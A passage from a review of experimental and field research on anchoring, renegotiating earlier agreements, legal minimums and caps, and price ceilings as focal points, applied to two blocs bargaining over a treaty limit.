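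Participants first estimated the chance of an impasse and rated their relationship with the seller, then made up to four counteroffers. The seller rejected every counteroffer below the opening demand. The last counteroffer is therefore a proxy for the final price, even though many pairs never agreed on one. Three of the four opening offers for the plant were above the buyer's limit, so a buyer who respected the limit could not have accepted them.

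Higher opening offers led to higher counteroffers in both experiments. Each step up raised the last counteroffer by about 0.5 standard deviations in the plant sale and 0.38 in the café sale. Higher offers also made buyers expect an impasse and think worse of the relationship. These effects were not significantly weaker in the café sale, so adding issues reduced the benefit of an ambitious offer more clearly than the harm. The experiments did not test the advantage of moving first, because the seller always opened.

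The researchers asked participants about eight possible mechanisms. Anger and the impression that the seller was unpleasant best explained why higher offers made buyers expect an impasse and rate the relationship lower. The explanation for the higher counteroffers is less clear. Petrowsky and colleagues credit selective accessibility in their abstract, but their detailed results show that higher offers made buyers think less about the plant's benefits. Buyers who saw higher offers were also more likely to say they had moved far enough from them. Of the three mechanisms that should have helped the seller, only perceived power worked as the researchers expected. Sellers who asked for more seemed more powerful, and buyers who saw them that way offered more.

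The results suggest that part of a first offer's effect comes from what it implies about the person making it, but they do not refute either account of anchoring. People may be unable to report how a number influenced them, and the questions came after the bargaining. A buyer who answers a $36 million offer with $24 million may feel that $12 million is a large enough adjustment, even if the opening offer still raised the counteroffer.

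De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, tested whether a number's anchoring effect depends on where the number comes from. They recruited 462 people in Maastricht and paid them according to their results. In each game, a producer named a price between 0 and 1,100, and a retailer accepted or rejected it. Neither knew what the product was worth to the other. Before naming a price, most producers had to say whether their price would be above or below a certain number. Some knew that a computer had drawn this number at random, while others knew that it came from the retailer or from a silent partner who shared the retailer's profits.

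Each extra point in the random number raised the producer's price by about 0.22 points, although the number contained no information about the retailer. Numbers from people who wanted a low price had a similar effect. With about 30 producers in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two effects. Still, it shows that a number can influence a bargainer even when it does not come from a powerful or angry opponent. The retailers did not profit from being able to send a number, and de Haan and Linde suggest that the retailers did not realise how to use it.

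### Experience and information

Two decades before the 2025 meta-analysis, Orr and Guthrie published a smaller one that combined 19 results from 16 articles. They found a correlation of 0.497 between an early number and the negotiated outcome. They wrote that each extra dollar in an opening offer goes with about fifty cents more in the final price. This holds only if opening offers and final prices vary by the same amount, because a correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, not how much one changes with the other.

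Unlike Petrowsky and colleagues, Orr and Guthrie included early numbers that were not offers. In one experiment, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 elsewhere. They paid an average of $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733, respectively. Buyers have good reason to consider the seller's alternative, so this difference may not reflect a bias. Orr and Guthrie also did not examine impasses, and they found only one unpublished study.

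The effect was weaker among people with relevant professional experience, for whom the correlation was 0.37. It was also weaker when negotiators knew something about the other side's position (0.38) than when they had little information (0.54). These differences are tentative because few studies covered experts or well-informed negotiators and the margins of error overlapped.

Anchoring can affect experienced people too. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which insurance professionals advised on a claim under a policy with a limit of either $150,000 or $500,000. None would have paid the full amount, yet the most they would pay averaged $51,111 under the lower limit and $79,352 under the higher one. In another test by the same researchers, anchoring had no significant effect on insurers' proposed settlements.

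De Haan and Linde cite one study in which experienced bargainers did worse when they moved first, and another in which anchoring disappeared among people with experience of buying and selling a good. They point out that experienced people may remember numbers from earlier deals, which could act as anchors and hide the effect of a new one, such as an opponent's opening offer.

### Counteroffers and precise numbers

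The person who receives a first offer can reply with a counter-anchor. In *Optimizing Counteroffers*, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 26 million eBay negotiations. They treated the seller's list price as the first offer and the buyer's reply as the counteroffer. When the buyer's offer was one percentage point lower relative to the list price, the final price was about 0.8 points lower. But lower offers failed more often, and fewer than half of the negotiations ended in a sale.

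They checked the result in an experiment with 213 people who imagined selling a bicycle listed at $160. A counteroffer of $80 led sellers to expect a final price of about $116, compared with $136 after a counteroffer of $120. The expected chance of an impasse rose from 34% to 59%. Sellers also expected a lower price when the buyer's offer came later, about $123 after two and a half weeks compared with $130 after ten minutes.

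*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023), which also uses eBay data, puts a buyer's best opening offer at 80% of the list price on average. The best offer ranged from 33% to 95%, depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal. Final prices did not simply fall midway between the two opening positions.

Ambitious first offers can do more harm when people negotiate repeatedly. In a market experiment in *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), people who used them as anchors made less profit overall, because more of their talks failed and the rest took longer. But an extreme first offer can sometimes help secure a deal. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which students considered a final settlement offer of $12,000 for a faulty car. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had first offered $2,000 rather than $10,000, presumably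 because the concession looked more generous.

Some researchers think that a precise offer, such as $10,150, anchors a negotiation more strongly than a round one because it seems to have been calculated. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that the findings on precision come from a few papers, and they call for large replications. Such an effect would favour precise numbers, whereas Schelling expected round ones to attract agreement. A bloc that proposed a cap of 52 might look better informed than one that proposed 50, but it would have to explain why it would not accept 53.

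### From first offers to a second round between states

The 2025 meta-analysis covered only numbers that came from offers, so its correlation of 0.62 does not measure the effect of an inherited limit such as the blocs' old cap of 100. De Haan and Linde's random number is a closer match, since nobody was demanding it. At their rate of 0.22, negotiators who inherited a cap of 100 would propose a new cap about 11 units looser than those who inherited a cap of 50. That difference would matter in a range from 40 to 100, but it would leave most of the range open. The rate comes from a single price named by strangers in a laboratory, so it is only a rough guide.

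The research on first offers applies more directly to what the blocs propose once the new talks begin. If A opens at 45 instead of 70, it can expect a stricter cap in any deal but a greater risk of no deal. How much that risk matters depends on what happens if the talks fail. An eBay seller who rejects an offer can wait for another buyer, but the blocs can negotiate only with each other. A might take the risk if the old cap would stay in force, and avoid it if there would be no cap at all.

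Most of the known moderators suggest that anchoring will be weaker between states than in the plant sale. Diplomats have experience, they usually discuss several issues at once, and after some years under a treaty they know a good deal about each other. A's delegates could also use Galinsky and Mussweiler's remedy by settling on their own target before they discuss the old cap. But both blocs have known the old number for years, whereas the buyer in an experiment may have seen the seller's offer only a minute earlier. None of the experiments described here had two parties agree on a number, live with it and then bargain over it again, so they cannot show whether accepting a number gives it more influence than merely seeing it.

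## Experiments and loan records on renegotiating an earlier agreement

Economists who study contracts have tested what happens when two parties renegotiate terms they both accepted. A buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know exactly what they will need, then reopen it when circumstances change. The traditional view was that the old contract matters in these talks only as the fallback, because either side can insist on the original terms if the talks fail.

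Hart and Moore (2008) proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. As Fehr, Hart and Zehnder explain in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), the theory assumes that people do not feel entitled to anything outside the contract. But if the contract allows several outcomes, each side may hope for the best of them. If a contract lets the buyer pay anything from $100 to $140, the seller may resent getting $110, even though she would have accepted a fixed price of $105 without complaint. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to performs grudgingly, which Hart and Moore call shading. A state could shade on a treaty by admitting inspectors as late as the text allows.

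### Moving a delivery date

In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) separated entitlement from the fallback with an experiment on students in Munich. A buyer wants a delivery next week but doesn't yet know which day will suit. Delivery is worth 100 points to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other day. Wednesday has a 40% chance of being the right day and each other weekday has 15%, so the seller offers a price for Wednesday.

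If the buyer accepts, both sides then learn the right day and what delivery on that day would cost the seller. If the right day is Friday, the buyer can ask to move the delivery. The seller can refuse, agree at the old price, or ask for a markup. If the buyer rejects the markup, the good arrives on Wednesday at the old price.

In the control, the players met only after the uncertainty was over and had no earlier contract. Bartling and Schmidt copied each control pair's costs, possible gains and fallbacks from a pair with a contract. For example, if talks failed after a contract at 60, the seller would get 40 points and the buyer would lose 10, and the matching control pair got the same payoffs if they failed to agree. Control sellers could also deliver at the other pair's contract price, but for them it was only a number the experimenters had assigned.

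Sellers who cared only about money should have asked for a markup of 49 or 50 in both versions. Sellers with a contract asked for 14.9 on average, 45% less than the 27.0 in the control. They also moved the delivery for no extra charge in 20.7% of cases, compared with 9.1% in the control. Buyers with a contract were less tolerant of a given markup, rejecting 10 of 171 markups of 25 or less, while control buyers rejected 1 of 77. Overall rejection rates did not differ significantly, because sellers with a contract asked for less.

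Having agreed to the old price seems to have given it extra influence. The fallbacks were identical, so they cannot explain the gap. Mere exposure to the price is also a poor explanation, since both versions included it.

Bartling and Schmidt considered whether buyers had removed the greediest sellers from the contract group by rejecting their first offers. When they dropped the highest 12% of markups from the control group, its average markup was still 24.3. The screen display may also have contributed, because sellers with a contract saw the markup directly while control sellers named a whole price, and asking for a markup of 27 may feel greedier than asking for a price of 91.

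The contract made the change cheaper but not rare, since buyers accepted 92.2% of the markups that sellers requested. If bloc A wants a stricter cap and bloc B can ask for something in return, B might therefore ask for less when both have already signed a cap. But 54 of the 57 sellers who charged nothing extra faced costs no higher than for Wednesday. A stricter cap usually leaves B worse off, so B resembles a seller whose costs have risen, and those sellers rarely moved the delivery without charging extra.

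### When the first deal was lopsided

Hart and Moore expected a contract to be a stronger reference point if the parties had agreed on it in a competitive market, because a market price seems objective. To test this, Bartling and Schmidt had two sellers compete for the original contract. The winner later renegotiated alone with the buyer.

| | Average original price | Markup with a contract | Markup in the control | Reduction |
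|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 64.3 | 14.9 | 27.0 | 45% |
| Two competing sellers | 24.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 12% |

The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), concludes that the effect does not depend on competition, though its estimate of the difference was imprecise. Across all four versions of the experiment, a contract reduced markups by about a quarter, so the 45% figure comes from the more favourable case.

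Competition made the sellers more demanding later. Sellers with a contract asked for a markup of about 35 on average, which would leave the buyer and seller with equal profits at a price of 24.8 and a cost of 20. They seem to have used the second round to correct a bad first deal. A cap of 100 gives A hardly any benefit, so A may likewise return with a much larger demand, even though it signed the treaty.

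### How loss aversion can block a change

In *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, Herweg and Schmidt (2013) explain sticky contracts without relying on grievance. In their model, each side compares a new deal with what the old contract would have given it, judging the price separately from the other terms, and weighs a loss k times as much as an equal gain.

Suppose that moving the delivery is worth 50 to the buyer, and the seller asks for a markup of m. Without loss aversion, the buyer accepts any markup up to 50. With loss aversion, the buyer feels the higher price as a loss of km and accepts only if

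50 − km ≥ 0, which means m ≤ 50/k.

If k is 2, the highest acceptable markup is 25. The estimates that Herweg and Schmidt cite put k between about 1.6 and 2.6, which gives a limit between about 31 and 19. The result depends on the buyer considering the price separately from the gain. A buyer who combined a gain of 50 with a markup of 40 would see a net gain of 10 and accept.

The obstacle is greater when the change also costs the seller something. If the cost is c, the seller wants at least kc in compensation, while the buyer will pay at most the gain divided by k. They can agree only if the gain is at least k² times the cost. Suppose k is 2 and a change worth 50 to the buyer costs the seller 20. The seller wants at least 40 and the buyer will pay at most 25, so they keep the old terms and give up a joint gain of 30.

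The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of the blocs, where B lost 30 and A gained 45 when the cap was lowered from 100 to 70. If losses count double, B wants a payment of 60 and A will pay no more than 22.5. If conditions change so that B would gain 45 and A would lose 30 from raising the cap to 130, that deal fails for the same reason. Loss aversion therefore makes an old limit harder to tighten or loosen, even when a change with compensation would benefit both sides.

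A weak first limit could still make later tightening easier by changing B's reference point, even though B would resist each further step. Herweg and Schmidt assume that parties with no contract compare a deal with their outside options, which for the blocs means having no cap. Without a first limit, B would count a cap of 70 as a loss from complete freedom, which is probably a larger loss than moving from 100 to 70.

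When circumstances change enough, the parties in the model adjust, but too little. In one example, the best quantity to trade equals the value of a unit to the buyer, and both start at 1. With k at 2, the traders keep the quantity at 1 until the value rises above 4 or falls below 0.25. If the value reaches 8, they trade 2 units instead of 8. A treaty limit that followed this pattern would stay fixed through moderate changes in technology and, after larger changes, move only part of the way to the new best level. Schelling's theory predicts that the limit would instead jump to another conspicuous number.

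Loss aversion cannot explain all of Bartling and Schmidt's results, and fairness seems to have mattered as well. In the loss-aversion model, the size of a price change does not depend on the original price, but sellers asked for more than twice as much when competition had forced that price down.

### One number or a range

A first agreement can set a single number or leave some discretion for later. In a 2011 experiment by Fehr and colleagues, a buyer chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a price range, and two sellers competed for it. The seller's cost then turned out to be either 20 (an 80% chance) or 80 (a 20% chance). A price range let the buyer choose a price to suit the cost, while under a fixed price the buyer and seller could trade only if the cost was low.

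The seller could deliver normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Low-quality deliveries therefore measure shading.

The same three researchers combined these results with new sessions in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015). When costs were low, sellers with a fixed price shaded in 6% of cases and those with a range in 23%, even though sellers with a range received more on average (48.7 compared with 40.7). Buyers earned more with fixed prices (78.8 compared with 72.1), even though they lost the trade whenever costs were high.

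In another version, buyers who chose a range could make a non-binding announcement of the price they planned to pay. When costs were low, shading with a range fell to 12% but remained above the 4% for fixed prices. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked more shading, so an informal promise could also create a sense of entitlement.

Fehr and colleagues also let some buyers replace the contract without the seller's consent. When costs were low and buyers had a fixed price, they usually kept to it, and the shading rate stayed at 6%. Sellers apparently did not feel entitled to an increase just because the buyer could have granted one. When costs were high, buyers raised the fixed price in 80% of cases so that the trade could go ahead, and sellers then shaded in 15% of cases. When buyers cut the agreed price, sellers shaded more than half the time, but such cuts were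 rare, so this figure is based on few cases.

Buyers earned the most in this version when they started with a fixed price and revised it when necessary. This supports setting a simple first limit and revising it when both parties need a change, rather than giving someone discretion from the start. It also suggests that a bloc will react worse to a change that benefits only the other side than to one that solves a shared problem.

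Brandts, Charness and Ellman (2012), in *Let's Talk*, found the opposite ranking when people could talk freely. Their buyers and sellers traded in pairs, without competition. With no communication, buyers earned 22% more from rigid contracts than from flexible ones. With open chat, buyers earned 34% more and sellers 26% more from flexible contracts than from rigid ones, and pairs chose flexible contracts three times as often. The 2016 version adds controls, which show a similar shift that differences in who chose each contract could not explain.

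Flexible contracts did best when the chat clarified what the buyer would pay in each situation. Fehr and colleagues had allowed only one-way announcements of two prices, which may explain their weaker result. Diplomats talk at length, so the free-chat version resembles treaty talks more closely. But both players could see when the seller's costs rose, whereas states may disagree about whether the conditions for an adjustment have been met.

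The results of these experiments also conflict on whether competition is necessary. Fehr and colleagues found in 2011 that contracts no longer served as reference points without competition, but Brandts and colleagues found an advantage for rigid contracts in pairs that had never faced it. A possible reason is that a related 2009 experiment by Fehr and colleagues removed competition by imposing the contract terms, which, as Bartling and Schmidt point out, also removed voluntary agreement. States do not bid against one another for a treaty, so an old limit is more likely to affect them if voluntary agreement is enough to make it a reference point.

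### Past loan terms and new loans

Loans to repeat borrowers provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Anchoring on Credit Spreads* (2015), Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues studied 15,536 bank loans made from 1987 to 2008 to firms that had taken an earlier loan at least a year before. They looked at the spread, the interest a firm pays above a benchmark rate. A new spread should depend on the firm's current risk and on market conditions, not on the spread it paid last time.

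The researchers predicted the spread on each new loan from the firm's finances, credit rating and other current information. On average, the actual spread was about 20% of the way from the predicted spread to the old one. Firms therefore tended to pay more than predicted if credit was expensive when they last borrowed, and less if it was cheap.

Even when market spreads had moved by more than 25% since a firm's last loan, the most common change in the firm's own spread was zero. About 11% of repeat loans were in the zero-change group after market spreads had fallen this much, and 9% were after they had risen. The pattern held for firms that borrowed just before the 2008 financial crisis and again during it, although market spreads had risen by about 35%.

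Dougal and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- The old spread might reveal something about the firm's risk. But of nine measures, including debt, sales growth and later stock returns, only the past volatility of the share price supported this explanation, and the effect was very small.
- A bank and a firm might have agreed to smooth out changes in interest over time. But the old spread still mattered when the firm changed banks.
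- Some apparently new loans might be old ones with minor amendments. But the effect remained when the new loan began after the old one had expired.

Loans that begin after the old contract has expired are especially relevant to a treaty with an expiry date, because the old terms are no longer the fallback. The researchers favour anchoring as the explanation but say they cannot rule out loss aversion. Anchoring predicts a partial pull toward the old number, while the cluster of loans at exactly zero change fits loss aversion better. That cluster would also fit a focal point, if repeating the old rate is the easiest way to end the bargaining.

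If caps behaved like spreads, two blocs that would otherwise have settled on 50 would settle on about 60 after an earlier cap of 100. That is a pull of about 0.2 of the distance to the old cap, close to the 0.22 that de Haan and Linde measured with a random number. But Dougal and colleagues estimate the typical mispricing at perhaps 0.15 percentage points, or about $375,000 a year on a $250 million loan. Governments might examine an old number more carefully if it mattered more to them.

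The effect was stronger when the previous loan was recent and the lead bank was the same. An earlier draft, *Anchoring and the Cost of Capital* (2010), also found that it was strongest when the firm's chief executive or finance chief had not changed. There was also some evidence that competition among lenders weakened the effect. The blocs face no such competition, which could make the old number harder to move away from.

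### Promises and refusals

People may also stick to old terms because they think reopening a deal is wrong. In a field experiment by Iyer and Schoar, described by Fehr and colleagues, customers ordered custom-made pens from wholesalers and then demanded a lower price. Many wholesalers refused, even though this meant losing a valuable sale. Either loss aversion or a belief that the demand was improper could explain the refusals.

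Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021), in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, tested the role of promises. One player could promise to roll a die, which would probably earn the other player $10 but could cost the first player up to $6. In one version, the first player got a surprise chance to ask the other to share the cost. Only about half of players asked, even though asking carried no financial risk, because a refusal left the payoffs unchanged and the other player could not punish the request.

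Players were nearly 35% more likely to roll after the other player agreed to share the cost. They also thought the duty to roll was stronger after an acceptance than after a refusal. Some players who felt bound to roll either way may have avoided asking because a refusal would make keeping the promise less satisfying. For the blocs, failed talks may similarly weaken the existing treaty. If B asks for relief from a costly cap and A refuses, B may feel less obliged to comply, even though the text has not changed.

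### From two traders to many states

Each agreement in these experiments had two parties, so a party that refused a change blocked it only for itself and one partner. Many treaties need the consent of a large group. If each of ten states independently accepted a revision as often as Bartling and Schmidt's buyers accepted a markup, all ten would accept 44% of the time. Old limits may therefore last longer among many states, even if each state is no more attached to them than the traders were. Rules that let a majority revise a limit, or let willing states go further on their own, would reduce this problem.

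The states may also have different reference points. One might judge a new cap against the old one, another against its own current level, and a newcomer against having no cap. A payment that satisfies the first may be too small for the others. Delegates also need approval from ministers and legislators who took no part in the earlier talks and may not feel bound by the result.

In the laboratory, the original contract took effect automatically if renegotiation failed, and a seller who shaded (complied grudgingly) harmed only one buyer. A state, by contrast, can withdraw from a treaty or delay carrying it out, and its partners may struggle to prove the delay was deliberate. Grudging compliance by one state can also give the others a reason to do less, so a stricter limit that leaves some members resentful could achieve less than its number implies.

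## Legal minimums, caps and ceilings in the laboratory and in real markets

Governments and laboratory experimenters can impose a limit and later remove it, so researchers can compare what people demand before, during and after the limit. Most people in these studies had no say in the limit. If they come to feel entitled to it, the feeling must have a different source than in Bartling and Schmidt's contracts, where having agreed to the old price seemed to matter.

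### A minimum wage introduced and removed

Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, tested a minimum wage on 240 students in Zurich. Each session had six firms and 18 workers. In every period the computer matched each firm with three workers, and the firm offered all three the same wage. Before seeing the offer, each worker named the lowest wage they would accept. A worker offered less than that earned nothing in that period, so someone who cared only about money would have accepted any wage.

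Each group played fifteen periods without a minimum wage and fifteen with a minimum of 220 points. Five groups began without the minimum and five with it, so the figures for "before" and "after" come from different people. In two extra sessions, the researchers replaced the legal minimum with a voluntary guideline of 220. The table gives averages in points.

| | Before | In force | After removal |
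|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum: lowest wage workers would accept | 145 | 223 | 157 |
| Legal minimum: wage paid | 188 | 238 | 213 |
| Voluntary guideline: lowest wage workers would accept | 115 | 154 | Not tested |
| Voluntary guideline: wage paid | 175 | 206 | Not tested |

Before the minimum wage of 220 was introduced, 92% of wages were below that level. Firms could then have complied by paying exactly 220, but in 93% of cases they paid more, with good reason, because 49% of the workers' demands were now above 220. Falk and colleagues suggest that a legal minimum changes how people judge a wage. Paying 220 seems generous when a firm could pay 100, but not when 220 is the least the law allows.

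That explanation is incomplete, because the median demand was still higher once the minimum was removed and firms were free to pay less. It was 200, compared with 150 in groups that had never had a minimum. More workers also asked for almost nothing, so the mean was only 12 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The researchers describe the lasting rise as "a kind of ratchet effect" in workers' idea of a fair wage. They think workers got used to high pay and came to see it as a right, but the experiment could not show whether the legal number or the high wages had this effect.

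Firms may also have contributed to the ratchet. Falk and colleagues calculated that the most profitable wage, given what workers would accept, averaged 177 before the minimum and 184 after it, with medians of 180 and 200. Actual wages were 25 points higher after the minimum than before it, so some firms were probably slow to try lower offers.

In Chowdhury and Crede's cartel experiment, high prices mostly disappeared when sellers got new partners. But the Zurich workers met different firms in every period, and many still held out for higher pay. A sense of entitlement or an anchor could explain this, since workers would carry either from one firm to the next. A focal point could also explain it, because everyone in the session had experienced the same minimum and could expect the others to remember it.

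The voluntary guideline raised average demands by 39 points, half as much as the legal minimum did. Hardly any workers asked for more than 220, so they seem to have treated the guideline as a target and the legal minimum as a starting point. Two sessions are not much evidence, but they show that a non-binding number can raise demands.

Something similar may happen in real labour markets. Falk and colleagues cite research by Katz and Krueger on American fast-food restaurants, most of which had paid starting wages below a new minimum just before it took effect. Few then used an option to pay teenagers less than the minimum. Of the managers who did not use it, 62% thought they could not attract qualified teenagers at the lower wage, even though most of their restaurants had recently done so. Managers may also have wanted to avoid paying two people differently for the same work. The experiment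 could not test this because each firm paid all its workers the same.

### When the people a limit protects cannot refuse

The Zurich workers could turn down a low wage, which cost the firm money. In *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2012) gave workers no decisions to make. They put 640 people in Berlin into groups of five, each with one consumer, two firms and one worker at each firm. Each firm set a price and a wage, and the consumer saw both before buying up to ten units from either firm or both. Workers could earn a decent wage only if their firm offered it and the consumer was willing to buy from that firm.

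The game lasted 40 periods. Halfway through, the experimenters either introduced or abolished a minimum wage of 3 or 6 points per unit. An equal division of the gains would have required a wage of 10.

Wages did not stay higher after the experimenters abolished a minimum wage. Removing a minimum of 6 lowered the average wage offer from 6.69 to 3.20, and removing a minimum of 3 lowered it from 4.92 to 3.33. The new averages were slightly below the 3.74 and 3.51 that firms offered in the groups that had not yet had a minimum.

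The law did affect how much consumers cared about the workers. Some consumers split their purchases equally between the firms even when prices differed, and some bought everything from the more expensive firm because it paid its workers more. After the experimenters introduced a minimum of 6, both habits weakened by more than the changes in prices and wages could explain. Economists call this effect crowding out, where people make less effort to be fair when a rule seems to ensure fairness. Across both minimums, 18 of 64 consumers bought everything from the more expensive firm at least once before the law, and 7 did so afterwards.

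Consumers became more generous again after the minimum was abolished. The number who bought everything from the better-paying firm at least once rose from 2 to 15 of 64, and the researchers' estimates suggest that consumers then cared more about workers than those in groups that had never had a minimum. Such concern was still too rare to keep wages up, and most consumers bought from the cheaper firm when prices differed.

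The two experiments suggest that people's sense of entitlement outlasts a limit only if they can refuse a worse deal. Bloc A can refuse, because no treaty exists without its consent. People outside the talks depend on delegates to protect them, so they are more like the Berlin workers. Their governments may also feel less pressure to do more while a first treaty is in force, as the consumers did under the minimum wage, though consumers in a laboratory are weak evidence about voters.

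### Caps on damages

A minimum wage limits what an employer can offer, while a cap on damages limits what a court can award to someone who sues over an injury. The cap changes the award both sides expect at trial, and therefore what each will accept to settle beforehand.

Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes two experiments that tested a low cap and a high one. Students playing the two sides in a personal injury case read the same file and privately predicted what a judge had awarded. They then had 20 minutes to settle, with extra costs after each failed round of offers. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

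In the earlier experiment, reported in *Damage caps and settlement*, Babcock and Pogarsky (1999) gave students the case of a pedestrian who fell through a street vent and wanted $1 million for pain and suffering. Some pairs learned that the law capped such awards at $250,000. The cap brought the two sides' predictions closer together, and more pairs settled. This result can be explained without anchoring, because nobody who understood the law could expect more than $250,000.

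Pogarsky and Babcock (2001), in *Damage Caps, Motivated Anchoring, and Bargaining Impasse*, then made the injury less serious and set the cap at $1 million. The judge had awarded $325,000, so the cap made no difference to the outcome of a trial, but it still changed the bargaining among the 462 student participants. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards, and the gap between the two sides' predictions widened. Fewer pairs settled, and Landeo reports that the settlements were larger.

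Pogarsky and Babcock call this motivated anchoring, meaning that people move towards a number more readily when it suits them. Ordinary anchoring would move both sides in the same direction, so the blocs would still settle, but on a looser cap. Motivated anchoring makes agreement less likely. For example, an old cap of 100 could raise B's idea of a reasonable result from 70 to 85, while A still thinks that 50 is reasonable. Each bloc has to predict how far the other will go, although there is no judge's decision to predict.

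Negotiators can also be selective about which precedents they use. Landeo describes a study of teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, where school boards and unions commonly compare their district with similar ones nearby. Each side chose comparisons that favoured its own case. Two blocs with several earlier agreements might likewise disagree about which one counts as the precedent.

Simply warning people about this bias does not seem to help. In experiments that Landeo reviews, students who read about it still made predictions that favoured their own side. The gap narrowed, and more pairs settled, when the experimenters also told students to list the weaknesses of their own case. This resembles the remedy in Galinsky and Mussweiler's plant sale, where thinking about the other side's position cancelled the advantage of the first offer.

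A cap can influence people who have no stake in the result. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999), in *Anchoring in the Courtroom*, studied mock jurors who decided on both compensatory damages, which make up for a loss, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant. Caps on punitive damages anchored both kinds of award, even though they limited only one, and the effect appeared again in a second experiment. If treaty limits work the same way, a cap on one activity could affect what negotiators consider normal for a related activity that the treaty does not limit.

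### The European Union's deficit rule

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced a ceiling on the annual deficits of European Union governments, which should not exceed 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). States agreed on this ceiling among themselves, so it is closer to the blocs' treaty than a minimum wage is.

Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, estimated how the rule changed deficits among members and candidate countries from 1970 to 2017. Countries that adopted the rule differed from the others in income, inflation and many other ways, so they gave more weight to countries and years without the rule that resembled those about to adopt it. They then compared the whole spread of budget balances as well as the average.

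The rule moved about 20% of the observations into the range between a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and a surplus of 3.3%. Of these, 86% would otherwise have been larger deficits and 14% larger surpluses. The average balance improved by 1.5% of GDP. It improved by about 3.1% among the countries with the largest deficits and worsened by about 1.2% among those with the largest surpluses. Caselli and Wingender call the rule a "magnet" because it seems to have attracted governments from both directions.

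The evidence is weaker for surpluses, where the effect was small and not statistically significant. The band is also nearly eight percentage points wide, and its midpoint is a deficit of about 0.5%, so a country could move into it without ending up near 3%. Governments just inside the limit seem to have cut their deficits further, by around 1% of GDP, even though they might have been expected to relax, perhaps because they wanted a safety margin.

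Many countries exceeded the 3% deficit ceiling, but their deficits would have been larger without it. A limit can therefore improve conduct even when compliance is poor. Caselli and Wingender did not test why, but voters or lenders might treat 3% as a reference point and punish governments that exceed it. Many countries adopted the ceiling when they joined the European Union, so the researchers had to assume that membership did not affect deficits in other ways.

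The limit was still 3% in 2017, a quarter of a century after the treaty, but governments had changed their conduct a good deal. Anyone who judges a first limit only by whether it is later tightened would miss that kind of progress.

### Price ceilings as targets

Lawmakers set price ceilings to protect buyers, but a ceiling can also help sellers keep prices high. To collude tacitly, meaning without an explicit agreement, sellers need a price that each expects the others to charge. The legal maximum can be that price, or what Schelling called a focal point. A ceiling set above the competitive price could therefore lead to higher prices than no ceiling at all.

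In an early test, Knittel and Stango (2001), in *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, studied US credit cards in the 1980s, when most issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates. They found that well over half of the issuers charged exactly the maximum. Many of these issuers may have wanted to charge more but were prevented by law. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate them from issuers that would have charged less if they had set their rates independently, and concluded that a significant share of the issuers at the ceiling would have charged less.

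Several details fit this conclusion. Matching was more common where a few issuers dominated the market and less common where the ceiling was higher, presumably because issuers have more reason to undercut each other when rates are very high. More companies entered the business where the model showed collusion, as one would expect if rates there were unusually profitable, and fewer entered where the ceiling was actually holding rates down. By the end of the decade the market had become national, and Knittel and Stango found that tacit collusion had become harder to sustain.

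Martin and Verboven (2026), in *Price Caps and Coordinated Effects*, studied petrol stations in Belgium, where the law caps fuel prices. In their daily data on about 3,000 stations from 2016 to 2019, many prices were exactly at the cap or a whole-number discount below it, as expected if sellers take the cap as their starting point. They estimate that the caps restrained only a limited share of stations and led a large share to coordinate on higher prices. They calculate that removing the caps would lower prices by about as much as the collapse of an explicit cartel.

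The Belgian estimate depends on a model of what stations would charge without a cap. Gatsios, Genakos and Papadokonstantaki, in *The impact of price ceiling regulation*, had more direct evidence, because they could observe which stations a new ceiling affected. They studied isolated markets with few sellers. Stations that had been charging more than the ceiling cut their prices, as the law required, while those that had been charging less raised theirs by widely varying amounts. Among these cheaper stations, those better placed to collude adjusted faster.

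In *The impact of maximum markup regulation on prices*, Genakos, Koutroumpis and Pagliero studied the repeal of a rule that limited how much wholesalers and retailers could add to their costs. Compared with products the rule had never covered, both wholesale and retail prices fell after the repeal, which suggests that wholesalers had been using the maximum markup as a common target. The Zurich workers kept asking for more after their minimum wage was removed, but these sellers did not manage to keep their prices up. One possible reason is that a seller, unlike a worker insisting on a high wage, can hold a high price only if competitors do the same.

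### Why laboratory markets give a different answer

Experimenters have looked for the same effect and have not found it. Engelmann and Normann (2009), in *Price ceilings as focal points?*, found that prices in laboratory markets were lower with a ceiling than without one. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too difficult for a focal point to matter. They designed a market to make the effect as likely as possible, but sellers with a ceiling colluded no more often than sellers without one. In both studies, prices were close to what theory predicts for sellers who each maximise their own profit without coordinating.

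Engelmann and Müller suggest that researchers may need to reinterpret the field studies. If a ceiling is holding prices down, sellers will charge the maximum without colluding, and researchers whose model underestimates what sellers wanted to charge will mistake compliance for coordination. This is a serious objection to the credit card study and could apply to the Belgian one. It does not explain why the cheaper stations that Gatsios and colleagues observed raised their prices, or why prices fell after the repeal of the markup rule.

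The difference may instead come from the sellers' experience. Petrol station owners can watch the same few competitors for years and see what happens when someone changes a price, while students in a laboratory have only an hour or two. The cartel experiment by Chowdhury and Crede supports this explanation, although they did not design it to test ceilings. Every group could see the same maximum price, but sellers charged much more on average if they had once been able to agree on it.

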